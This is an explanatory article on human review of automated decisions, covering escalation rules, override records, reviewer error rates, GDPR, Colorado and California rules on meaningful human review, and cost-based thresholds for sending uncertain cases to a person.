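# Human review of automated AI decisions: when cases go to a person, what reviewers do, and how overrides are recorded

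## How an automated decision reaches a human reviewer

In human review of automated decisions, a person examines what a computer system has decided about somebody and changes it if necessary. Employers use such systems to screen applicants, lenders to price credit, insurers to settle claims, public agencies to assess benefits, and online platforms to remove posts. An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or settles in practice, without a person weighing the case. A system settles a decision in practice when, for example, a clerk forwards every output unread. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system to make or guide decisions, such as a city that runs software it bought from a contractor, not the developer that built it.

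Many deployers promise that a person looks at the hard or serious cases, but it is often unclear what this means in practice. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots). They found that writers tend to invoke human oversight without stating who reviews decisions, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule them. The same gaps occur with much simpler software, and they are easier to see in a single case.

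### One claim, from rejection to log

In an invented example, a man applies to his city for housing benefit. The city's software adds up his income from a national wage register and compares the total with a legal limit. The register still lists a warehouse job that he left two months ago, because the employer never reported his departure. That salary puts him over the limit, so the software rejects the claim.

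The city has an *escalation rule*, a written condition that takes a case out of automatic handling and sends it to a human reviewer. The rule holds back any rejection where the register and the applicant's documents differ by more than a tenth of monthly income. The payslip the man uploaded differs from the register by more than that, so his claim goes to a caseworker's queue. Cases also go to a person, regardless of the system's confidence level, if they fall into one of the city's *severity categories*, such as alleged discrimination or danger to a child, but his does not.

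The caseworker notices the two employers, asks for proof that the warehouse job ended, gets it, and grants the benefit. Her decision is an *override*, a reviewer's decision that differs from the system's output. The software then writes an entry with the claim number, the original output, her decision, her reason, her name and the time. If the city keeps these entries in an *append-only record*, staff can add new entries, but nobody can change or remove an earlier one without detection. If she later turns out to be wrong, staff add the correction as a new entry and leave the old one in place.

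*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch municipality consult before deciding whether someone is eligible for welfare. Avola encodes the written eligibility rules, and the city's public register of algorithms stresses that the caseworker has the final say. The study held workshops and interviews with eight participants, one of whom, from a municipal ombudsman's office, raised the possibility that personal data could be out of date. The paper uses this concern to construct a hypothetical failure in which a caseworker trusts the tool because it merely applies the law, misses the outdated record, and denies benefits to someone who qualifies.

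Quality-assurance staff in a Dutch city check whether caseworkers had good reasons for departing from Avola's automated recommendation. De Troya and colleagues suggest that time pressure and the duty to write a justification could push caseworkers towards agreeing with the recommendation.

### Four points at which a person can enter

The invented claim reached a person because a rule singled it out, but the city could have placed its staff elsewhere in the process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes between a person who acts as a gate, whose contribution is required for every decision, and one who acts as a switch, who can step in to change decisions that are otherwise issued by default.

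**Approval before the decision takes effect** requires a reviewer to sign off on every case, or every case of some type, before the outcome affects the applicant. The reviewer can stop only errors that the file reveals. Had the man uploaded no payslip, his record would have looked coherent, and a careful caseworker might well have signed the rejection. If only rejections need a signature, an award that is too low takes effect without approval. A batch of decisions that the city holds overnight and releases after review still counts as this type, since Baum and Laux's test is whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect, not how much time has passed.

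Having a person approve every decision is labour-intensive. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the literature on running machine-learning systems, notes that continuous manual checking raises cost and mental workload, and that reviewers may disagree about what counts as correct. It suggests selective oversight instead, but leaves open when to call a person in, which cases to prioritise, and how to settle disagreements.

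**Review of exceptions** is the selective version, and the one the invented city uses. Held cases cannot proceed until the caseworker reviews them, and all others pass without her. This directs her attention to cases that look wrong, but only if they look wrong to the software. In a worked example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, a checker compares a language model's answer with a set of reference documents and finds support for three of its four claims, a score of 0.75. The deployer has set the threshold at 0.85, so the answer goes to review. Another common signal is how much the model's answers vary when it is asked the same question several times, but this cannot catch an error that the model repeats consistently and confidently. *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of work by the European Data Protection Supervisor,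 says that most systems cannot accurately judge their own limits, so they may fail to hand over unusual cases. The man's claim would have been one of these cases without the payslip.

**Auditing a sample of decisions afterwards** can find such silent errors if the auditors draw cases at random and look for evidence beyond the original file. It also shows patterns that aren't visible in any single file. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of monitoring whether a system treats groups fairly across many decisions. In the invented city, an auditor might notice that one warehouse operator accounts for a cluster of stale entries.

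*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a real case of after-the-fact review, in which tutors read logs of conversations between students and an AI system and give structured feedback on the answers. The students have already received those answers by then. All after-the-fact review has this limit, which Baum and Laux describe as correcting the system's future behaviour rather than the decision already made. A city can reopen the claims that its auditors find, but claims outside the sample stay as they are until someone checks them. A random sample can also miss rare errors. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 200 has about an 82 percent chance of containing no wrong decisions.

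**Review at the affected person's request** can catch errors that the file doesn't reveal, because only that person may know, for example, that a warehouse job has ended. European data protection law includes a right to obtain human intervention, which Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* treats as human review after the fact. But this route depends on people knowing about the decision, understanding it and having the energy to contest it, and people who are overpaid seldom complain.

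A process that depends on a reply can fail badly, as it did at Michigan's unemployment agency. The agency's fraud-detection system, MIDAS, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). If people didn't answer, MIDAS charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, without any human involvement.

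Complaints can also fail to reveal systematic errors. In the Dutch city, a complaint about a benefits decision goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. In its rights assessment, the city recorded no error metrics for Avola and wrote of errors that "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". De Troya and colleagues infer that staff may handle complaints one at a time, in which case nobody would notice that ten similar complaints had the same systematic cause.

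A deployer can use all four, and one often covers gaps in another. In a checklist, EDPS (2026) recommends matching the arrangement to the risk, with more formal and robust processes where the threat to people's rights is high and lighter ones elsewhere. Adding reviewers does not automatically increase review, however. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight template to a hiring system, writing down the roles revealed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two designated overseers.

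### What reviewers catch and what they spoil

Once a case reaches a reviewer, the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the automated output. Because that output can be right or wrong, there are four possible results. The numbers below are invented and describe 1,000 reviewed claims with a yes-or-no outcome.

| | Reviewer agrees | Reviewer disagrees (override) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine wrong** | 40 errors missed | 60 errors corrected | 100 |
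| **Machine right** | 855 correct outputs kept | 45 correct outputs spoiled | 900 |
| **Total** | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

The *catch rate*, r, is the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers correct (60 out of 100, or 60 percent). The *false-override rate*, f, is the share of the system's correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change (45 out of 900, or 5 percent). The *override rate* is the share of all reviewed cases in which reviewers change the system's output, whether or not the change is correct (105 out of 1,000, or 10.5 percent).

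A catch rate of 60 percent sounds respectable. Yet the errors fell only from 100 to 85, because reviewers introduced 45 new ones while removing 60. Write e for the share of outputs that are wrong before review. Then:

- override rate = e × r + (1 − e) × f
- error rate after review = e × (1 − r) + (1 − e) × f

Review lowers the number of errors only when e × r is larger than (1 − e) × f. Suppose the developer improves the software so that 5 percent of outputs are wrong instead of 10, and the reviewers stay exactly as they were. They now fix 30 errors per thousand claims and create 47 or 48. The city would have made fewer mistakes by leaving the outputs alone. (This counts every mistake equally. A city that thinks a wrongful denial far worse than a wrongful award could still come out ahead.)

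Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems to warrant stepping in. A more suspicious reviewer, who demands less evidence before stepping in, will usually catch more errors but also override more correct outputs. Better information, or more time with the file, can help reviewers catch more errors without overriding more correct outputs.

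The table also leaves out every claim that no reviewer saw. Suppose the 1,000 claims came from a pool of 10,000 containing 250 wrong outputs. The reviewers corrected 60 of those, so the whole process caught 24 percent. Even with very good reviewers, a poor escalation rule can leave many errors uncorrected because it never sends them for review.

Two failures lower the catch rate. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. A caseworker with this bias may read the payslip and still believe the register. *Rubber-stamping* is approving outputs without an examination that could have led to a different result. A reviewer who does nothing else has r = 0 and f = 0, and the process performs as it would without her. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts from earlier work four requirements for an effective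 overseer. She must be able to change the result (causal power), know enough to judge it (epistemic access), control her own conduct (self-control) and intend to do the job (fitting intentions). Even a conscientious caseworker is rubber-stamping when she approves an output if her screen shows only the system's conclusion, because she doesn't know enough to judge it.

A deployer can count overrides from its log, but it can't calculate r or f that way because nobody marks which outputs were wrong in ordinary work. One way to estimate them is to use *seeded cases*, which are test cases with known right answers that the deployer places unannounced in a reviewer's queue. The city might plant fifty claims with stale wage entries to see how many its caseworkers correct, and some sound rejections to see how many they wrongly overturn. The estimates become less reliable the less the planted claims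 resemble real ones.

### What the review is for

Catching errors is the most obvious reason to involve a person in an automated decision, but Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a human might play, including slowing the process down and protecting the reviewer's own job. They complain that policymakers who require a human rarely say which role they have in mind. For decisions about individuals, the three most important purposes are correcting errors, giving the affected person a hearing, and assigning responsibility.

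The table measures one purpose of human review, *correction*. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives a small example, in which a credit system turns down an adult because somebody mistyped her age, and a human notices the mistake from her photograph. A more serious example comes from Michigan. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found that 93 percent of the fraud findings MIDAS made alone were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those where a human reviewer took part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the reviewers' effect, and 44 percent is still a very high error rate for a process that includes human review.

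Correcting an error is different from giving someone a *hearing*. A review essay in Jotwell, an online law journal, argues that when a bureaucracy can take away people's benefits or liberty, their fellow citizens owe them both accurate processing and a chance to plead their case to someone who understands what the loss would mean. It cites an American court case, *Morgan v. United States*, for the principle that "the one who hears must be the one who decides". The invented caseworker corrected the error by comparing documents, and if she had found the proof in another database, the man would have received the right answer without speaking to anyone. If the city instead had kind, patient officers listen to him for half an hour but gave them no power to change the outcome, the error would remain and the *Morgan* principle would not be met.

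Another argument for human review is *responsibility*. A named human decision-maker gives the public someone to hold to account, and has a reason to be careful. Crootof and colleagues accept this argument when the reviewer has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. When she lacks them, they call her a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for results she could not affect, and say she may serve as a "moral crumple zone", protecting the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it. Both terms come from work on automation by M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang. Suppose the city has one supervisor sign 400 rejections in an eight-hour day, a little over a minute each. She will have corrected almost nothing and heard nobody, but she will have signed the man's rejection and can be blamed for it when newspapers report the stale wage register.

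## What the law counts as human review

Human review matters in law both before and after a decision takes effect. Beforehand, a person's involvement can determine whether the rules on automated decisions apply at all. Afterwards, the person affected may be able to demand that someone look at the case again. In the invented housing example, the city might argue that it makes no automated decisions if its caseworkers study every rejection before it goes out. An applicant whom the software rejects outright needs to know what kind of review he can demand.

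### When a reviewer takes a decision outside the rules

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

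Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A deployer therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "approve" on every case, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. A supervisor who signs 400 rejections a day may have the authority to change them, but she does not have time to consider much data.

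The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a case against Uber in April 2023. Drivers had lost their accounts over suspected fraud, and Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge those staff had. A deployer that relies on its reviewers therefore needs evidence about them, and showing that a review team exists will probably not be enough.

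Sometimes one organisation calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score on a woman whose loan application a lender then refused. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA gave her only general information. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender issues the refusal. Otherwise the agency could say it had made no decision, and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

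The United Kingdom has had its own version of these rules since 5 February 2026, in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no *meaningful* human involvement in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. British deployers can automate more decisions than European ones because the tightest restrictions now cover only decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. They must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

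California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also exempt some decisions that involve a person. They cover technology that uses computation to "replace or substantially replace human decision-making", as quoted in Mondaq's *CCPA finalizes rules on implicit bias risks*, which concludes that a business cannot avoid the regulations through nominal review. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the regulations take effect on 1 January 2027. It adds that many systems may fall outside the regulations because the underlying privacy law covers only certain businesses.

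All of these laws give a deployer a reason to add a human reviewer and to overstate what that person does. The EU's AI Act differs in that adding a reviewer does not exempt a company from its oversight requirement. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 will require designs that let overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Article 14 does not by itself entitle a rejected applicant to have the decision reviewed.

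### Colorado's presumption that a score mattered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services and public benefits. To meet this test, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. The law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 AI law that never came into operation.

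Colorado's AI law may apply even when a person makes the final decision. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, says the law has no categorical exception for human review. It also suggests that few outputs would count as trivial, since an employer would have little reason to use a tool whose results made no difference.

The statute excludes several kinds of decision that organisations commonly automate. It does not cover content moderation, so people whose posts a platform removes gain no right to a review under it. It also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so it might not cover a system like Michigan's MIDAS. It excludes administrative routing too, as long as the routing does not materially influence who gets a service. An escalation rule would probably count as routing if it only chooses which caseworker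 opens a file, but it might not if it determines whether anyone opens the file.

On 19 November 2026 the Colorado Department of Law adopted rules that make it easier to establish that a tool influenced a decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the central provision. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision-making process, the law presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. The deployer needs evidence to rebut this presumption.

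Staney lists several kinds of evidence that the rules accept:

- The decision-maker independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output.
- She had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- She had the authority to conduct her own review, and the subject-matter expertise for it.
- The employer reached a decision that was not consistent with the output.

One example in the rules is a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because she saw the score while deciding, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. If she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, she cannot rebut the presumption.

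The adopted wording is stricter than the draft the department circulated in October. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the draft presumed influence when a decision-maker saw the tool's result *and* the decision matched it. In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, seeing the result is enough, and the deployer can use a mismatch as evidence in its defence. The change matters most for a manager who studies an application properly and then agrees with the software. She has no mismatch to point to, so her decision looks like rubber-stamping unless she has kept notes of what she read.

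An employer might respond by hiding the score until the manager has recorded her own decision, which could avoid the part of the presumption about outputs reviewed before or during the process. But according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an output may also count as material influence if the deployer uses it to filter, organise or narrow the information considered, or to make the decision without meaningful human involvement. If software picks 20 of 400 applications for the manager to read, it has excluded the other 380 even if she never sees the scores.

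The presumption concerns only whether the law covers the tool. It does not establish that the employer discriminated against anyone, and rebutting it would not defeat a discrimination claim, because Colorado's anti-discrimination laws apply separately.

### What someone can demand after a bad decision

If a covered tool materially influences a decision that goes against someone in Colorado, that person can request "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. The Colorado General Assembly defined the term in some detail. The deployer must designate a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and the reviewer must:

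- consider relevant, available primary evidence;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, its categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it.

In the housing example, this would require more than checking that the software had added up the register correctly. The statute does not define "primary evidence", but the term presumably covers documents like the man's payslip. The word "available" makes it unclear whether the reviewer has to ask for the payslip if the man never uploaded it.

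The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* partly addressed this problem. It required a deployer that turned someone down for lack of information to say what was missing, but it let the deployer refuse to accept that information until the person asked for human review. The review could therefore also be the applicant's first chance to complete the file, which would make it closer to a hearing than a second reading of the same documents would be.

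The reviewer also depends on the software's developer for information. The statute requires developers to give deployers instructions for meaningful human review where applicable, along with the system's known limitations. Developers do not have to reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets. A reviewer can therefore know that "length of employment" was a principal factor without knowing how much it lowered the score. This may be enough to notice a wrong employment date, but it helps much less if the date is right and the model gives length of employment too much weight.

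People can separately ask how to correct inaccurate personal data, but the deployer does not have to correct opinions, predictions or scores. The man could have the old warehouse job removed from his data. An applicant labeled a "poor cultural fit" by a model has no false entry to correct, so human review is her only way under this law to challenge that judgment.

#### Deadlines, and the ban on AI assistance

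After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to send a notice that explains the tool's role. If the person then asks for a review, Staney reports that the adopted rules give the deployer 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish. For example, an employer might reject an applicant on 1 March, send the notice 30 days later, and receive her request that same day. It could then take until mid-May, 75 days after the rejection, to finish the review, and may well have filled the job by then.

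The August draft partly addressed this. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* says that deployers would have had to suspend the adverse outcome during the review when possible. A city that wants to stop an existing benefit can fairly easily keep paying it during the review, but an employer that has rejected an applicant may have nothing to suspend except hiring someone else.

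The adopted rules also say that AI "may not assist" in the review, as Staney reports. This guards against a reviewer using a second system to check the first and repeating its mistake. The practical effect depends on which tools the ban covers. The August draft barred automated decision-making technology, which the statute defines to exclude tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. A reviewer could still have software translate a letter from a foreign employer if the adopted ban follows the same definition, but not if it covers all AI.

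Reviewers can also lack independence from the people whose decisions they check. Ogletree, another law firm, quotes the August draft as requiring an "independent reviewer" who, whenever feasible, was neither the original decision-maker nor one of that person's subordinates. The draft also required the reviewer to have subject knowledge suited to the nature and consequences of the decision. The statute itself requires neither a different person nor a particular level of subject knowledge, so these protections depend on the rules. Without them, a company could train the manager who rejected an applicant and designate her to review the rejection.

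#### When a company can refuse

A Colorado deployer must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The National Law Review (2026) lists factors in the adopted rules, including the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses on these grounds must support its refusal with specific evidence.

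This gives severity some weight without creating a fixed severity category. A lender would find it harder to justify refusing to review a mortgage denial than a slightly worse rate on a small loan, because the denial does more harm. But cost and staffing also count, and a company partly controls both. If it has no qualified reviewers because it never hired any, the regulator will have to decide whether that excuses the company or counts against it. The burden of proof helps here, since a general claim of being busy is not specific evidence.

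Many medical and insurance decisions fall outside the right. Colorado's new law exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, except in employment decisions. Health-care providers qualify for the exemption only if they operate from within Colorado. The law also treats insurers that are subject to the state's separate statute on algorithms as complying in their insurance business.

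Arizona's HB 2175, a law on health insurers, instead requires a medical director to individually review denials that rest on medical judgment. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The review happens before the denial goes out, so the patient does not need to request it. This protects people who are too ill to appeal, but it also increases the director's caseload, which includes all such denials and not only the contested ones.

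The GDPR gives a firmer right to human intervention than Colorado does, with no limit based on commercial reasonableness, but it covers fewer decisions because it applies only to those that were solely automated. Suppose a bank officer rejects a woman's loan application after a quick look at a low score. In Europe, she would have to argue that the officer's involvement was only a token gesture, or that the bank drew strongly on a score produced by someone else. In Colorado, she could request a review even if the officer had thought about the case for some time, provided that the score materially influenced the result.

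In California, a business generally has to let people opt out of covered automated decisions. One way it can avoid offering the opt-out is to let people appeal to a human reviewer who can change the result.

### Cost, volume and the timetable

Technology, banking and other business associations said Colorado's rules might conflict with existing laws and left little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. In October, the US Chamber of Commerce objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the department had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations, or failing that, a grace period or staged dates. It also wanted the presumption of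 material influence narrowed to match the statute.

The cost of human review depends heavily on which part of the law applies. Suppose an employer rejects 5,000 applicants a year using a covered tool. If 3 percent ask for a review and each review takes 40 minutes, the employer spends 100 hours a year on them. If it instead wants to show that the tool did not materially influence any of the rejections, it needs evidence that a reviewer spent time on each one and analyzed it independently. At 15 minutes per applicant, that would take 1,250 hours. Many employers may find it cheaper to accept that the law covers them, send the notices and review cases on request.

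Staney acknowledges that the evidence would be hard to produce because recruiters bought ranking tools to get through applications faster, and managers tracked recruiters' speed without recording how they decided. On this view, the rules expose work that employers were already skipping when they cut the time spent on each applicant. To object that there are too many applications to review is therefore partly to admit that the promised human judgment was not taking place. The objection still has some force for a small company with one person to read a large number of applications, many of them written with AI.

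The department replied to the timetable complaint mainly by saying in its cover letter, as Crenshaw describes it, that the Attorney General would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies come into compliance. Crenshaw objects that such a statement does not bind future enforcement and leaves the key words undefined. This seems right, but the statute protects companies more firmly. If a violation can be fixed, the Attorney General must usually give the company notice and 60 days to fix it before suing, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The "commercially reasonable" limit also partly addresses the complaint about cost.

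The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay instead urged the department to adopt stronger rules. The Chamber acknowledged that the October draft contained constructive revisions. But the adopted presumption appears to be broader than the one in that draft, so business groups did not get what they wanted on that point.

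It is still uncertain when enforcement of the law will begin. In late November the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) describes the remaining steps: the Attorney General issues a formal opinion on the rules, the department files the rules and the opinion with the Secretary of State, and the rules become final 20 days after publication.

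xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has meanwhile challenged the law in federal court. It has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until about 17 December, to ask the court to block the law. Under a court order in the case, the Attorney General cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. Moore & Van Allen note that xAI might not file one. The law's start date is still 1 January 2027, so companies could have duties on that day that the state cannot yet enforce.

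### Which requirements an outsider could check

These laws describe a competent reviewer in overlapping terms, but they leave out different things. The table compares four tests. "Independence" covers independence from the machine and from whoever made the original decision.

| | European guidelines | California, to count as human involvement | Colorado, to rebut the presumption | Colorado, review on request |
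|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Can change the decision | Can change the decision | Can conduct her own review | Can approve, modify or override |
| **Time** | No separate test | No separate test | Time reasonably necessary | 45-day limit, no minimum |
| **Information** | All relevant data | The output and other relevant information | Substantial information besides the output | Primary evidence and an account of how the output arose |
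| **Competence** | Competent to change the decision | Knows how to interpret the output | Subject-matter expertise | Training in the review |
| **Independence** | More than a token gesture | Own analysis of the case | Independent analysis | No defaulting to the output, no AI assistance |

*Authority* is probably the easiest to verify. An auditor can log in with a reviewer's permissions and see whether the software allows changes to a result or only comments. She can also look for past cases in which a reviewer changed a result. Formal authority can still mislead her if managers punish reviewers for using it, and she would need interviews to find that out.

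Timestamps can also help show whether a review was real, though they are better at exposing a sham review than at confirming a good one. A reviewer who closes a 60-page file after 50 seconds has not read it, but a file left open for half an hour proves very little, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. Under Colorado's law, review time matters only when a deployer tries to rebut the presumption. For reviews on request, the 45-day limit keeps applicants from waiting too long, but the statute sets no minimum time for the reviewer to spend.

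Access records can show which documents a reviewer opened, so an outsider could check part of the *information* requirement. In the housing example, an auditor could see whether the caseworker ever opened the payslip. *Competence* is harder to check, because a certificate shows that a reviewer attended a course but not that she can spot an outdated wage entry. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court objected that the company had not even shown what qualifications its reviewers had.

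The ban on defaulting to the output may be the most important requirement, and it is the hardest to verify because a single decision rarely shows how the reviewer reached it. If the software was right, a conscientious reviewer and a lazy one will both approve the result. Testing reviewers with planted errors could distinguish them over many reviews, but the Colorado General Assembly did not require such tests or set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could give its reviewers authority, training and the right documents and still find that they correct only one error in ten.

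The applicant is in the worst position to check any of this. She may learn from her notice that a person was involved, but not what that person did. One sample notice in the August draft, addressed to a student, included the words "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". The student could not tell from this whether the reviewer spent an hour reading her bank statements or two seconds clicking a button.

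She can't sue under the new law to find out, either, because it creates no private right of action. Only the Attorney General can enforce its duties on disclosure and review. The Colorado General Assembly gave his department $46,190 to implement the law in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the work would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time position. From January 2028, he must report each year how many actions he has filed and how many cure periods he has offered. He does not have to report how many people asked for human review, how many got it, or how often it changed the result.

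## Sending uncertain cases to a person: thresholds, costs and capacity

A deployer that cannot afford to have a person check every decision has to choose which ones to check. Many escalation rules are based on the system's confidence. The system estimates the chance, p, that its output is wrong, and the case goes to a reviewer if p is above a threshold. The laws described above set standards for reviewers but let the deployer set the threshold. A sensible threshold depends on what a review costs, how much harm a mistake does, and how good the reviewers are.

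### Chow's reject rule

The standard rule for rejecting uncertain cases comes from engineering work on character-reading machines. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. The machine rejects a character when it declines to name it, which leaves the job to someone else. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow's 1970 paper with the cost-based model of rejection.

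Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c. An answer with a chance p of being wrong has an expected cost of p, so the system should answer when p is below c and reject when p is above it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a yes-or-no example in which c is 0.2. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to a yes, so the system doesn't need exact probabilities as long as it puts each case on the correct side of both thresholds.

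Chow's rule uses a single fixed cost for everything that happens after a case is rejected. This works if rejected cases go to a reviewer who is always right and whose reviews all cost the same. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost varies by case, which helps when some files take longer to read than others. But a reviewer can also miss an error or change a correct output, and the deployer has to include those mistakes in the cost.

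### Adding a reviewer who makes mistakes

Let c now be the cost of one review in money, including staff time and delay, and let L be the loss from any wrong final decision, whoever made it. If the output takes effect without review, the expected loss is p × L. If it goes to a reviewer with catch rate r and false-override rate f, the deployer can expect to pay:

- c for the review itself;
- p × (1 − r) × L for errors that the reviewer misses;
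- (1 − p) × f × L for correct outputs that the reviewer spoils.

Review is worth it when these three add up to less than p × L, which simplifies to:

p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × L

The left side is what the reviewer saves by catching errors, and the right side is what she costs in time and new mistakes. Solving for p gives the threshold:

**p > (c/L + f) / (r + f)**

As an invented example, suppose a review in the city's housing-benefit office costs €6 and a wrong decision costs €600, so c/L is 0.01.

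| Reviewers | Catch rate r | False-override rate f | Escalate when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Fairly good | 60% | 2% | 4.8% |
| Fairly good, but overrule too often | 60% | 5% | 9.2% |
| Poor | 20% | 2% | 13.6% |

With perfect reviewers, the formula reduces to Chow's rule. As reviewers get worse, fewer cases are worth sending to them. If a claim has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, sending it to the fairly good reviewers saves the city about €19 on average, while sending it to the poor ones loses about €5. A city that learns its caseworkers miss most errors would do better to improve their reviewing before sending them more cases.

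Review can do harm even when it is free (c = 0). With the fairly good reviewers, the threshold is still 3.2 percent, and below that level they spoil more outputs than they fix. If c/L is larger than r, no case is worth sending, even one that is certainly wrong.

The formula counts only the correction of errors. If an applicant has a legal right to a review, or if the city thinks she deserves a hearing, a low p is no reason to deny her one. The calculation also doesn't apply to cases in the severity categories, which go to a person whatever their score.

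The formula also gives all mistakes the same weight. Suppose a wrongful denial costs €3,000 and a wrongful award €600. The fairly good reviewers should then see any denial with more than a 1 percent chance of being wrong, but only awards with more than a 16 percent chance. Denials need a lower threshold because catching a wrongful denial saves more money, and because a reviewer who wrongly overturns a correct award creates a wrongful denial. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that chooses two thresholds together by minimising the total cost, and reports that this did better than Chow's rule on real data in earlier research.

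### How many reviews the staff can do

The threshold determines which cases are worth reviewing, but the deployer may not have enough people to review them. Suppose the city makes 10,000 decisions a day, its rule escalates 8 percent of them, and a proper review takes 12 minutes. Reviewing those 800 cases properly would take 160 hours a day. Ten reviewers who can each spend six hours a day on files have 60 hours between them, or 4.5 minutes per case.

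The city would need 27 reviewers to give every case its 12 minutes. If it kept its ten reviewers working at that pace, they would finish 300 cases a day and the backlog would grow by 500 a day. After twenty working days, 10,000 people would be waiting. The city could also have reviewers hurry, which can easily happen without a formal decision because the queue still empties each evening.

Hurrying through every case may be much worse than reviewing fewer cases. Suppose that 120 of the 800 escalated outputs are wrong, and that 75 of those are among the 300 with the highest p. Suppose also that reviewers catch 60 percent of errors when they spend 12 minutes on each case but only 20 percent when they spend 4.5, and that they wrongly change 2 percent of correct outputs at either speed.

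| | Cases reviewed | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4.5 minutes on every case** | 800 | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| **12 minutes on the riskiest** | 300 | 45 | 4 or 5 | about 40 |

These catch rates are invented, and the city would have to measure how quickly its reviewers get worse under time pressure. But it can't assume that r stays at 60 percent when it cuts the review time by more than half. If r falls to 20 percent, the threshold that produced 800 cases is too low, even after accounting for the lower cost of each review.

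Reviewing only the riskiest 300 cases would also miss errors, because the other 500 contain 45. Their average error rate is 9 percent, well above the 4.8 percent threshold, so the city would be releasing decisions it knows are worth checking. But its managers could cite these figures in a budget request, which they couldn't do if reviewers rushed through all 800.
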